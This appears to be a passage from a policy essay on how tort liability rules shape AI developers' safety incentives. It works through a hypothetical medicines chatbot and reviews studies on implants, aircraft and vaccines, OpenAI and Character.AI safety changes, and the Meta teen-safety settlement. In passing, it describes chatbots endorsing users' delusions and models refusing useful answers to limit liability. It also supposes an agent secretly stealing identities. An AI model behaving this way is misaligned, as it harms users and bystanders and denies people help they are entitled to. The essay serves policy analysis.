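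CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme would transfer easily to AI. Reactors are in known places under one regulator, while a model runs inside thousands of products. For a hosted model, though, the law could treat all injuries from the same fault in the same version as one accident, and the developer's logs would show who used that version. A greater difficulty is that there would be few contributors. Five leading developers would each have to promise $3.2 billion to match the nuclear total, and similar training methods might give several of them the same fault in the same year.

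The table applies invented versions of these schemes to the $6 billion disaster caused by a developer with $1 billion. The nuclear-style version has a $300 million insurance layer and up to $500 million from each of five developers. The last column shows the remaining loss, which falls on victims, their own insurers and public programmes such as Medicaid.

| Scheme | Who pays | Limit | Left with the public |
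|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Developer | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Compulsory insurance of $300 million | Insurer, then developer | $1.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Minimum capital of $2 billion | Developer | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Industry fund of $2 billion | Developer, then fund | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Nuclear-style scheme | Insurer, then all five developers | $2.8 billion | $3.2 billion |

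Under the nuclear-style scheme, claimants receive almost three times as much as they would with no requirement, but the developer that caused the disaster pays only $500 million, the same as each of its rivals, and keeps the rest of its money. A legislature could instead make that developer pay everything it has before the others contribute, and claimants would then receive $3.3 billion. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses beyond what the private market can absorb, which would shift some of the remaining $2.7 billion in losses from victims to taxpayers.

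## What each liability rule rewards a developer for doing

Compensation comes after an injury, but a developer decides what to spend on safety long before one. It can adopt a fix it already knows about, look for a better one, test for faults, tell people what it finds, or release a model more slowly or to fewer people. A developer that cared only about profit would do these things only when they saved or earned more than they cost. Real developers have other motives too, but liability changes their financial incentives.

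### When a known fix pays

The original medicines chatbot injures 400 people a year, causing $600 million in losses. Fix A costs $150 million a year and cuts those annual losses to $150 million. Let q be the share of the losses that the developer pays. This share will be well below 1 if many injured people never sue, can't prove their case or settle cheaply.

Under strict liability for all harm, the developer's yearly costs, in millions of dollars, are 600q without Fix A and 150 + 150q with it. Fix A is cheaper when

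150 + 150q < 600q, so q > 1/3

Under design-defect liability, a developer that adopts Fix A has done what the law requires and owes nothing for the remaining injuries. Fix A is then cheaper when

150 < 600q, so q > 1/4

Negligence gives the same threshold if the court thinks a careful developer would have adopted Fix A.

These results assume that the developer knows the figures, can pay what it owes and cares only about its average costs, and that courts apply the test correctly. They also assume that dissatisfied users pay less or leave, so the developer bears the whole $150 million cost of Fix A, including the $110 million of usefulness that its users lose. If users didn't react at all, Fix A would cost the developer only $40 million, and the thresholds would fall to about 9% and 7%.

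The threshold for design defects is lower partly because of how courts treat causation. Fix A would have prevented 300 of the 400 injuries. If nobody can tell which 300, there is a 75% chance that the fix would have prevented any given claimant's injury, so all 400 can win. If experts could identify the 300, the developer would pay only for those injuries, and the threshold would rise back to 1/3.

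The liability rule also affects q, so design-defect liability can be the weaker rule despite its lower threshold. A claimant who must pay experts to propose a safer design will win less often than one who only has to prove causation. If q is 40% under strict liability and 20% under design-defect liability, the developer adopts Fix A only under strict liability.

With no liability, only customers can reward a developer for making Fix A. If they fully understood the danger, they would value the fix at $450 million a year, and competition might lead developers to adopt it without lawsuits. The fix would be profitable only if customers recognised at least a third of the danger. But users immediately notice when a chatbot starts asking more questions, and don't notice when they have avoided a stroke.

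The consumer-expectations test gives the developer a reason to prevent failures that would shock people. If users regard a missed drug combination as an ordinary chatbot mistake, Fix A saves the developer nothing under this test. If a duty to warn were the only rule, the developer could satisfy it with a warning that costs far less than $150 million, but 300 people a year would still be injured in the earlier example.

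### Care and activity

Fix B costs more than the harm it prevents, so a developer won't adopt it under either strict liability or design-defect liability, even if q is 1. So when courts work perfectly, the developer takes the same precautions under both rules.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules in a simplified world where legal proceedings cost nothing and nobody minds taking a gamble at fair odds. Suppose a developer spends x on care, an accident that does harm h has probability p(x), and more care makes the accident less likely. The best level of care minimises

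x + p(x)h

Under strict liability the developer pays this sum, so it chooses the best x. Under negligence, a court that knows the best x makes it the legal standard. A developer that meets the standard pays only x. One that falls short pays x + p(x)h, which is more than the cost of meeting the standard, so the developer meets it.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of a risky activity they encourage. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. If he drives carefully and still hits a pedestrian, he owes nothing under negligence, and few judges would let a jury consider whether the view was worth the risk. Under strict liability he would pay for the extra danger, so he would take the longer route only if the view was worth that much to him.

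With Fix A, each conversation about medicines still carries 75 cents of expected harm. Under negligence or design-defect law, the developer doesn't pay for this harm, so it has no reason to discourage conversations worth less than 75 cents. Strict liability gives it that reason by making it pay. But many chatbots are free or charge a flat monthly fee, so the developer couldn't simply add 75 cents to the price of a conversation. It might stop advertising the chatbot for medical questions instead. A user who understands the danger to herself already has a reason to hold back, so Shavell's point matters most for hidden dangers and harm to bystanders.

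Negligence can also lead a developer to serve too few users. Fix A is worth its cost only above about 24 million conversations a year, so a small developer near that number might turn users away to avoid paying for it.

Shavell (2019), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticizes courts for usually refusing to apply strict liability to dangerous activities that are common, such as hunting, construction and piping natural gas. If courts keep this limit, developers will find it easier to avoid strict liability as powerful models become more common.

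### Why finding a fix can cost the finder money

*Alignment work* means research, training and testing meant to make a model reliably behave as intended. It includes applying known methods and finding new ones, and liability can affect the two activities very differently.

Suppose a research project could achieve Fix B's result for $50 million a year instead of $200 million. The developer has already adopted Fix A, so the new method would prevent another 80 injuries and $120 million of losses. Under strict liability, with q at 1, the developer saves $120 million and spends $50 million, so it gains $70 million a year.

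Under the risk-utility test, the developer owed nothing for those 80 injuries before the discovery, because preventing them cost too much. Now the fix costs less than the harm it prevents, so the law requires it, and the developer must spend $50 million a year to avoid liability. The research therefore prevents 80 injuries a year but leaves the developer worse off by the cost of both the fix and the research.

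If the developer doesn't deploy the new fix, injured users could sue over a design that it knew how to improve. Its own files, which wouldn't exist if it had never started the project, might also support punitive damages.

This is a serious problem for alignment research because so many failures of AI models have no good fix yet. A court could in principle call a developer careless for not looking for one. Courts sometimes demand more than an industry's usual practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat fell short of reasonable care because it lacked a working radio receiver, although few tugboats carried one. But radio receivers already existed, whereas a claimant who says a developer should have invented a fix must also show that the research would have succeeded in time, which will rarely be possible.

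Strict liability, too, can fail to reward research. The finder's yearly gain is $(120q − 50) million, which is positive only if q exceeds 5/12, or about 42%. At q = 50%, the gain is only $10 million, and the research may cost more than that.

The developer that finds the method also receives only part of the benefit. If five similar developers could use it, they would together gain $350 million a year under full strict liability, but the one that found it would gain only $70 million unless it could charge the others. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, describes safety research as a public good because many developers can use the same idea at once and an idea is hard to keep secret once used. He therefore suggests prizes and other subsidies. Under the risk-utility test, a prize would have to cover both the cost of the research and the $50 million yearly cost of the new duty.

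Once a method is public, the risk-utility test may require every large developer to use it. The developer that found it is then not at a disadvantage to competitors, and it can even gain an advantage. If its rivals need $110 million a year to get the same result, the fix still costs less than the harm it prevents, so they must adopt it, and the finder spends $60 million a year less than each of them. A developer that does no research can also face a new expense because a rival has published a method.

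A patent could turn the loss into a large profit. Suppose the finder licenses its method to four similar rivals for $60 million each. Each rival spends $110 million, including the cost of using the method, to prevent $120 million of harm. The finder collects $240 million and spends $50 million on its own fix. But patents may offer much less in practice. *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) made it harder to patent abstract ideas that run on a computer, and a developer can seldom tell which training methods a rival uses. A court might also decide that a patented method wasn't reasonably available to the rival.

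Reputation could reward the research too, but buyers would need an independent measure they trusted, because no user can see that a chatbot now injures 0.1 people per million conversations instead of 0.5. If users were willing to pay for even half of the $120 million reduction in harm, the fix would cover its running cost. Some alignment research needs less help because it makes the product visibly better, and a business will pay more for an agent that does what it is told.

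### Weil's case for strict liability

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats AI risk much as economists treat pollution. Developers don't bear all of the harm they might cause, so they spend too little on preventing it. Strict liability would make them pay for that harm. Weil thinks only strict liability rewards the search for new safety methods, because a duty of reasonable care would require only established ones. Strict liability would also spare courts from deciding what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

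Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that liability can work while experts still disagree about the danger. A regulator has to settle on an estimate of the danger before it writes a rule, whereas a developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to make the best estimate it can. Strict liability would also protect bystanders such as pedestrians, who, unlike users, can't switch to a competitor.

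Weil expects courts to apply negligence narrowly. When an SUV hits someone, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worthwhile or a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, he expects them to ask whether a developer used established alignment techniques, but not whether it should have built the model at all.

Ramakrishnan thinks this underestimates negligence. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could treat the release of a very dangerous model the same way. Under California's standard jury instructions, the test is what a reasonably careful person would have done, with no distinction between care and activity.

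He is persuasive about a model that nobody should have released. Weil's argument is stronger for smaller decisions, such as how widely to promote a useful but risky feature, and for research that nobody has done yet.

### Benefits the developer does not capture

Ramakrishnan's main defence of negligence is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm would discourage useful ones. Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year from conversations about medicines, before paying for Fix A or any injuries. Under design-defect law, it adopts Fix A for $150 million and keeps $50 million. Under full strict liability, it would also owe $150 million for the remaining injuries and lose $100 million a year, so it stops answering questions about medicines.

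Closing the service is good for society only if the benefits that the developer can't charge for are worth less than $100 million a year, or 50 cents a conversation. If they are worth $600 million, society loses $500 million when the service closes. If they are worth $50 million, the service costs society $50 million more than it provides, and it should close. It does so under strict liability but stays open under design-defect law.

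If users knew what the answers were worth, the developer could keep a valuable service open by charging more. Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore strongest when the benefits go to people who don't pay. For example, publishing the weights of a model that finds security flaws may help some attackers but help defenders more.

Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise useful activities separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change what the model does in a particular conversation. If someone asks about the safe dose of a common medicine, the developer earns almost nothing extra by answering but may owe damages if the person uses the answer for self-harm. The developer therefore has a reason to make the model withhold the answer, however large its research grant. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and no legislature is likely to create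 one. Developers might also shift from consumers to business customers, since consumers include more people with mental illness who might be harmed.

Weil thinks the threat of liability will mostly lead developers to adopt safety measures, if these preserve most of the benefit. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much benefit good fixes sacrifice. A negligence rule also leads to some unnecessary refusals, because courts make mistakes and even a successful defence is expensive. Ramakrishnan suggests judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early.

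Negligence has another advantage when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. A safeguard that only makes the disaster smaller, as in the earlier $6 billion example, saves the developer nothing under strict liability but might clear it of negligence.

SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, would make developers liable, without proof of carelessness, for some harms to people other than the user. It would apply when the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and neither the user nor a business that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. For example, a developer could be liable if a user told an agent to start a profitable business and it secretly stole people's identities. Developers would have a reason to look for new ways to prevent theft by their agents, but little reason to withhold sensible advice about medicines, because a person who gives such advice commits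 no tort. This seems better than strict liability for every injury a model contributes to.

### Contracts, regulation and compliance shields

Developers and their customers could allocate some of these risks by contract. A developer might promise generous compensation to a florist that uses its model and much less to a hospital. Setting terms this way would give the developer a reason to learn which uses are dangerous. This could work well between businesses with good lawyers, but it does little for consumers who never read the terms and nothing for injured people who have no contract with the developer.

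Kevin Frazier argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they don't intend. He wants uniform federal rules and worries that small developers couldn't afford to follow dozens of state laws. Weil replies that basic negligence rules are already similar from state to state, and that strict liability doesn't give developers a list of local requirements to follow.

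*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) takes a more moderate position, arguing that regulation should lead and tort law should fill the gaps. Regulation can address harms such as election interference, which seldom lead to successful lawsuits, and it can take effect without waiting years for a judgment. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't emerged yet. By 2026 he thought they were emerging and that regulation was urgent.

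A legislature could also shield developers from liability if they comply with a safety standard. Normally, compliance helps a developer's defence but doesn't guarantee that it succeeds. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. The original medicines chatbot injures people who use it normally, so Ball's shield wouldn't cover most of the resulting claims.

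A broader shield would reward a developer only for meeting the standard. If the standard required Fix A, the developer would adopt it when q exceeded 1/4, as under design-defect liability, but would gain nothing from going further. If the developer then found the $50 million version of Fix B, the discovery would not affect it until the standard changed, so it would have a reason to hide the discovery from the standard's writers. Certifiers that compete for developers' business may also be tempted to require less, and Ball includes safeguards against this.

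Van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislatures to be careful about such shields, because ordinary liability can encourage precautions that regulators haven't thought of. A shield would be most useful if the standard were demanding, changed often and required the developer to report what it learned.

### Why liability can discourage testing

Test results may prove that a developer took care, but they may also prove that its model was dangerous and that the developer knew. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He considers this especially worrying for AI because developers employ so many of the people who understand the risks.

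Suppose the developer suspects that its original medicines chatbot is dangerous but won't know that Fix A is worthwhile unless it runs a test. Without the test, claimants have little evidence, so q is 20% and the developer pays $120 million a year. If the developer runs the test, claimants can obtain the results, and q rises to 60%. The table leaves out the cost of the test.

| Rule | No test | Test, then Fix A | Change in yearly cost |
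|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | $120 million | $150 million | +$30 million |
| Strict liability | $120 million | $240 million | +$120 million |

The developer prefers not to test under either rule, although testing would prevent 300 injuries a year. Strict liability discourages testing more in this example, because the developer still pays for the remaining 100 injuries and the test has made them easier to prove. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about evidence of causation. If q were 60% with or without the test, the developer would pay $360 million without testing, so testing would save it $210 million under design-defect liability and $120 million under strict liability.

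Strict liability makes evidence of carelessness less important, but that evidence can still lead to punitive damages or a larger award for pain and suffering.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability, and they point to aviation, where the rules require documentation throughout a program's life. Their argument is compatible with Ramakrishnan's worry, because a record that the developer found a danger will usually help it in court if it fixed the danger but can be disastrous if it didn't. Records therefore help most if the developer was going to fix the problem anyway.

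Disclosure also affects other developers. Weil gives the example of a leading developer that publishes details of its training process. Competitors may use them to catch up, and the leaders may then rush and take less care. No court would hold the first developer liable for any resulting harm, so liability gives it no reason to consider this risk before publishing.

### Protected disclosure, required tests and audits

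A legislature could stop claimants from using a developer's test results in court. In the example, q would stay at 20%, and the developer would lose nothing by testing. But it would have no financial reason to act on the results, because 20% is below the threshold for Fix A under both rules. It could find the danger, keep the results private and leave the chatbot as it was. Injured people would also lose some of their best evidence. It makes more sense to protect a report to a regulator that can demand a fix, while keeping the underlying records available to claimants.

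Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that failed to look for harms or disclose them. In the example, multiplying the awards against an untested chatbot by slightly more than 1.25 would make testing worthwhile under design-defect liability, but under strict liability the awards would have to more than double.

A direct requirement to test is simpler. If the developer must run the test and keep the results, q is 60%, and the developer adopts Fix A under either rule. But somebody has to choose the tests. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy in April 2025, and a regulator's list might not have included one either. Laws in California and New York already require the largest developers to publish safety protocols, but these mainly concern catastrophes such as large cyberattacks. A broader law could require developers to test for the failures that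 their own behaviour specifications describe and those that users report.

Independent audits make it harder for a developer to run only the tests it expects to pass. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that don't hire competent, independent investigators, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe. But Frazier warns that there are too few qualified auditors and that companies may produce paperwork without becoming safer. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found people in Japan's nuclear industry overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while following formal procedures before the Fukushima disaster. An auditor should therefore be able to choose some of the tests without the developer's approval, and someone other than the developer should choose the auditor.

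### Alignment work and cheaper responses

A developer can reduce its liability without making its model behave any better, and the cheapest way is often to have the model refuse to answer. Suppose the medicines chatbot stops answering questions about combining drugs, and people guess instead. If three guesses in a million lead to an injury, 600 people a year get hurt, compared with 400 under the original design. The developer pays for none of these injuries, because the law rarely makes anyone liable for declining to give advice.

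Every liability rule has this bias to some extent, and strict liability for all harm has it most strongly. The risk-utility test accounts for lost usefulness, but only when somebody sues, and people sue over dangerous answers far more often than over missing ones.

Testers should count good answers as well as dangerous ones, so they can tell alignment work from training that only makes a model refuse. Suppose the original model gives 980 good answers and 20 dangerous ones to 1,000 difficult questions. If further training produces 995 good answers and five dangerous ones, the model behaves better. If the model instead refuses all 1,000 questions, it gives no answers, good or dangerous.

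Disclaimers cost even less than refusals. If courts accept vague disclaimers, they are most attractive to a developer under the consumer-expectations test and the duty to warn. A developer could also ban users who mention psychosis or suicidal thoughts, because those users are the most likely to be seriously injured. Such a ban leaves the model's weights unchanged and may send those users to a worse chatbot or teach them to hide their symptoms. By contrast, banning a man who uses a chatbot to stalk someone may protect his victim.

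Delaying a launch is often better than withdrawing from a market. Suppose that waiting two weeks for more tests costs a developer $10 million in profit and has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would do $150 million of harm. The delay prevents $15 million of harm on average, so it is worthwhile for society. Under strict liability, it is worthwhile for the developer only if q exceeds 2/3. Negligence can reward the same delay if a court would call the earlier launch careless and claimants could link their injuries to the missing tests.

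The table compares the rules as if each applied alone. The dollar figures are the yearly effect on a developer that finds the cheaper version of Fix B. They exclude research costs and any income from patents or reputation.

| Rule | Known fixes | Research into unknown fixes | Testing | Disclosure | Slower or narrower release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Only if customers notice the danger | −$50 million if adopted | Only for faults customers notice | Mostly good news | Only to protect reputation |
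| Negligence | Fix A if q > 1/4 | −$50 million | Shows care, but creates evidence | Can show care or knowledge of danger | Yes, if an earlier or wider release would be careless |
| Design defect | Fix A if q > 1/4 | −$50 million | Finds required fixes, but creates evidence | Often discouraged | Little, because courts compare designs |
| Consumer expectations | Only for surprising failures | Little, unless it prevents surprising failures | For surprising failures | Encourages lower expectations | Little |
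| Failure to warn | Little, if a warning is enough | Little | Discouraged if it reveals more to warn about | Yes, for dangers the developer knows or should know | Little |
| Strict liability for all harm | Fix A if q > 1/3 | +$70 million if q = 1; nothing if q < 5/12 | Finds savings, but makes causation easier to prove | Often discouraged | Yes, sometimes too much |
| Compliance shield | Those in the standard | $0 until the standard changes | If the standard requires it | If the standard requires it | If the standard requires it |

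## What happened when liability rose or fell

In theory, the threat of lawsuits can either make safety research profitable or drive companies out of a market. Economists have studied what happened when liability changed, mostly for medical devices, small aircraft and vaccines. Some measured how much companies invented and others measured accidents. These are separate outcomes, because a company that invents less may still sell safer products.

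### Effects on innovation

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Companies with higher liability costs generally did more research for their size. At the average liability cost, the effect was a 15% increase in research intensity, but at very high costs it turned negative. Because the study compared different companies at one time, causation could also run the other way. A company that invents a lot may sell newer and riskier products, and so pay more for insurance.

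The clearest case of liability reducing innovation began with a jaw implant. Its manufacturer, Vitek, went bankrupt in 1990 after the implants started breaking up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while its total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for any permanent implant.

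Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on patents. They compared implants with other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those had safety scandals. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but implant patenting then fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell at American companies relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so a general loss of interest in implants is an unlikely explanation. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not subtract the injuries some of them might have caused.

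A model developer that earned very little from medical apps and faced large claims over them could be in DuPont's position, and might ban medical uses. But DuPont could do nothing to make Vitek's implant safer, whereas a developer can retrain a model that has a fault in its weights. The 36% figure therefore illustrates the danger of suing suppliers over products they don't control, but it is a poor basis for predicting what would happen to alignment work.

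Lawsuits can also affect product launches and research differently. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that medical device companies, including those that were not defendants, introduced fewer new products in categories where someone had been sued. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the companies' patenting did not slow. An AI developer might similarly continue its research while releasing fewer models, which would be good for safety only if the old models were at least as safe as the ones it held back.

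Galasso and Luo also summarise their 2017 study of American states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Device patenting fell significantly in those states, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries. Deployers' liability could affect AI development in the same way. A hospital that must pay for dosing errors will want a model that makes fewer of them, even if nobody can sue the developer.

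### Accidents in small aircraft

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most product claims against manufacturers of small aircraft once a plane reached 18 years of age. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that cut-off to estimate how losing the right to sue affected accidents. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners and pilots seem to have flown somewhat less and changed how they flew when they could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer.

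The manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and could not redesign them, so the study isolates the behaviour of the people flying them. It is not evidence that developers would build safer chatbots if nobody could sue them. Pilots also have a great deal of control over whether a plane crashes, while a man whose chatbot endorses his delusions has much less control over what happens, and the neighbour he attacks has none.

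*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) covers the years before the Act. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and Nelson and Drews attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to this increase. People kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The recession of the early 1980s and the large stock of used planes probably also hurt sales, so it is hard to blame the whole fall on lawsuits.

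If liability makes hosted chatbots expensive or less likely to answer, some people will download a model's weights and remove its safeguards, which is a close equivalent of the homebuilt planes. The ageing fleet is a weaker parallel, because a developer can replace every hosted copy of an old model in a day.

### The 1986 vaccine scheme

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping-cough vaccine led several manufacturers to stop making it. Congress responded in 1986 with a statute that created the compensation fund that now handles most claims over childhood vaccines. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the statute also bars claims over a vaccine's design.

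Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein of three policies that made vaccines more profitable: the 1986 scheme, a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and Medicare coverage of flu vaccines. Clinical trials of new vaccines for the diseases concerned increased 2.5-fold. The last two policies were unrelated to liability, so the 1986 scheme cannot account for the whole increase.

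The number of trials also does not measure safety. In the 1990s American doctors switched to a whooping-cough vaccine that caused fewer reactions, although its manufacturers had little to fear from lawsuits. Japan had used such a vaccine since 1981, and American health authorities recommended the change. This is some evidence that safety can improve without design liability when a regulator approves each product and another public body advises doctors on which to use, but no American agency does either for chatbots.

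### Safety changes at OpenAI and Character.AI

Nobody has yet done a study like these on AI developers. The dates of lawsuits and safety changes are public, though.

| Date | Lawsuits and changes | Did training change? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Character.AI's age rating rises from 12 to 17 | No | Nobody had sued yet |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues; Character.AI announces crisis-line pop-ups, hourly reminders and changes to the model for minors | Partly | National press coverage |
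| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue; Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Partly | Investigation by the Texas attorney general |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI adds break reminders | No | Press reports about delusions |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI makes GPT-5 the default model | Yes | Planned product launch |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue; OpenAI announces plans for parental controls | No | Press coverage |
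| September 2025 | OpenAI tests routing and launches parental controls | No | Federal Trade Commission inquiry, Senate hearing |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 to respond better to distress | Yes | Work already under way |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | No | The same inquiry, a California statute, a bill in Congress |

OpenAI had started some of this work before the Raines sued. Three weeks earlier, it had admitted in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, and had promised better detection. This work may still have been a response to liability, because Garcia's case was already well under way and any chatbot developer could see that similar suits were likely.

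The Raines' suit seems to have affected the timing of OpenAI's response most. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day they sued, OpenAI said it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so now. It conceded that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and set out plans for the next 120 days, but noted that the work had already begun.

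Most of the changes did not alter the model's weights. The parental controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours and receive alerts about high-risk chats, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. Under the routing system, ChatGPT may switch to a different model for a single sensitive message, according to a statement by OpenAI's Nick Turley that Willison (2025) reproduced. Routing can reduce harm substantially without correcting the old model. Suppose an old model gives dangerous replies to 40 in 1,000 sensitive messages and a safer one to 10. If the router catches 80% of those messages, the combined rate is 16 in 1,000, but the old model still answers the messages the router misses.

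The October update to GPT-5 is the best example of alignment work in the sequence. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, had clinicians review them, and used them to train the model further. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the company had already mentioned this work at GPT-5's launch, before the Raines sued. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future releases. These permanent tests may matter more than any single update, since OpenAI had lacked such a test for sycophancy.

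How much the model improved depends on the measure. On difficult conversations about psychosis and other mental health problems, OpenAI's automated tests rated 92% of the new model's replies as compliant, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. That is an 89% drop in failures. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found only 39% fewer undesired replies, even though OpenAI considers GPT-4o worse than the previous GPT-5. The two tests may have used different conversations, and the clinicians often disagreed with each other. Still, a model trained on OpenAI's guides could easily do better on a test based on those guides than with independent judges.

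Commercial interest doesn't explain some of these changes well. OpenAI argues that safety is good business because people who get real help will want to subscribe. But The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes a leaked strategy paper that treated real-life interaction as one of ChatGPT's competitors. The October update sent lonely people back to their friends, which a company that thinks this way would expect to reduce use somewhat. Concern for users, or fear of lawsuits, bad press or regulators, probably played some part.

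The reasons for Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors are even harder to separate. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from the company in September 2025, more families had sued, California had just passed a statute on companion chatbots, and two senators had introduced a bill to keep minors off them. The ban protects minors whose age the company correctly detects, but not adults who use the same model.

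More than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). In a post that also reported on the coordinated ChatGPT cases, OpenAI described notifications to a contact the user has chosen and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It later gave ChatGPT short safety summaries of earlier warning signs. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries, which would make it hard to argue in court that such a safeguard reduces usefulness too much.

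### The social media verdict and settlement

Social media companies have faced design claims for longer, and their cases show what a court can get a company to change. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jurors found that YouTube had negligently designed or operated its platform and had failed to warn of the danger, and that both failures had harmed her (Los Angeles Superior Court, *Verdict Form* for YouTube, 2026). They reached the same conclusions about Meta, which owns Instagram.

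The plaintiff in the K.G.M. social media case won $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages (Calvert, 2026, *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*). Meta's share was $4.2 million (KSL, *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*). Her claim depended on separating the platforms' design from the videos and posts other people had put on them. In June the judge refused a new trial and rejected the companies' Section 230 defence (Insurance Journal, 2026). Because the claim was for negligence, the jury did not have to decide whether a platform is a product.

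Six million dollars is trivial for these companies, but the states had more leverage. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial brought by four states, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, plus over $1 billion to Texas (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). It admitted no wrongdoing. The four states alone had sought roughly $200 billion (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). Meta will pay the larger sum over ten years. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) argues that the deal is partly a way to constrain TikTok and YouTube.

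The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta must make. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must silence notifications at night and during school, stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has, remove cosmetic-surgery filters, offer a feed that is not personalised, and check ages more carefully. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data.

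*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that about $5 billion of Meta's settlement money depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. If they do, Meta's daily limit drops to one hour. The condition reflects a risk that AI developers share, that a company restricting its own product will only send teenagers to a rival. The settlement leaves infinite scroll in place, and the auditor's reports will probably be confidential. New Mexico, which stayed out of the deal and won about $942 million through its own case, says the settlement lacks protections the state obtained at trial, according to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026).

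The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that the changes leave Meta's business of selling young people's attention intact. They also mostly leave in place the algorithm that chooses what teenagers see. Restrictions suit a settlement because an auditor can easily check whether an app closes at midnight. A promise that a chatbot will stop endorsing delusions is much harder to check, so a similar settlement with OpenAI might consist mainly of time limits and parental controls.

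A settlement can set performance standards, as part of Meta's deal does. For example, Meta must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content. A chatbot settlement could set a maximum failure rate on long conversations that an auditor chooses and keeps secret. The developer could meet that standard by retraining the model or adding a filter, but not by making the chatbot refuse everyone if the auditor also counted good answers.

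### A better test of the effect on alignment work

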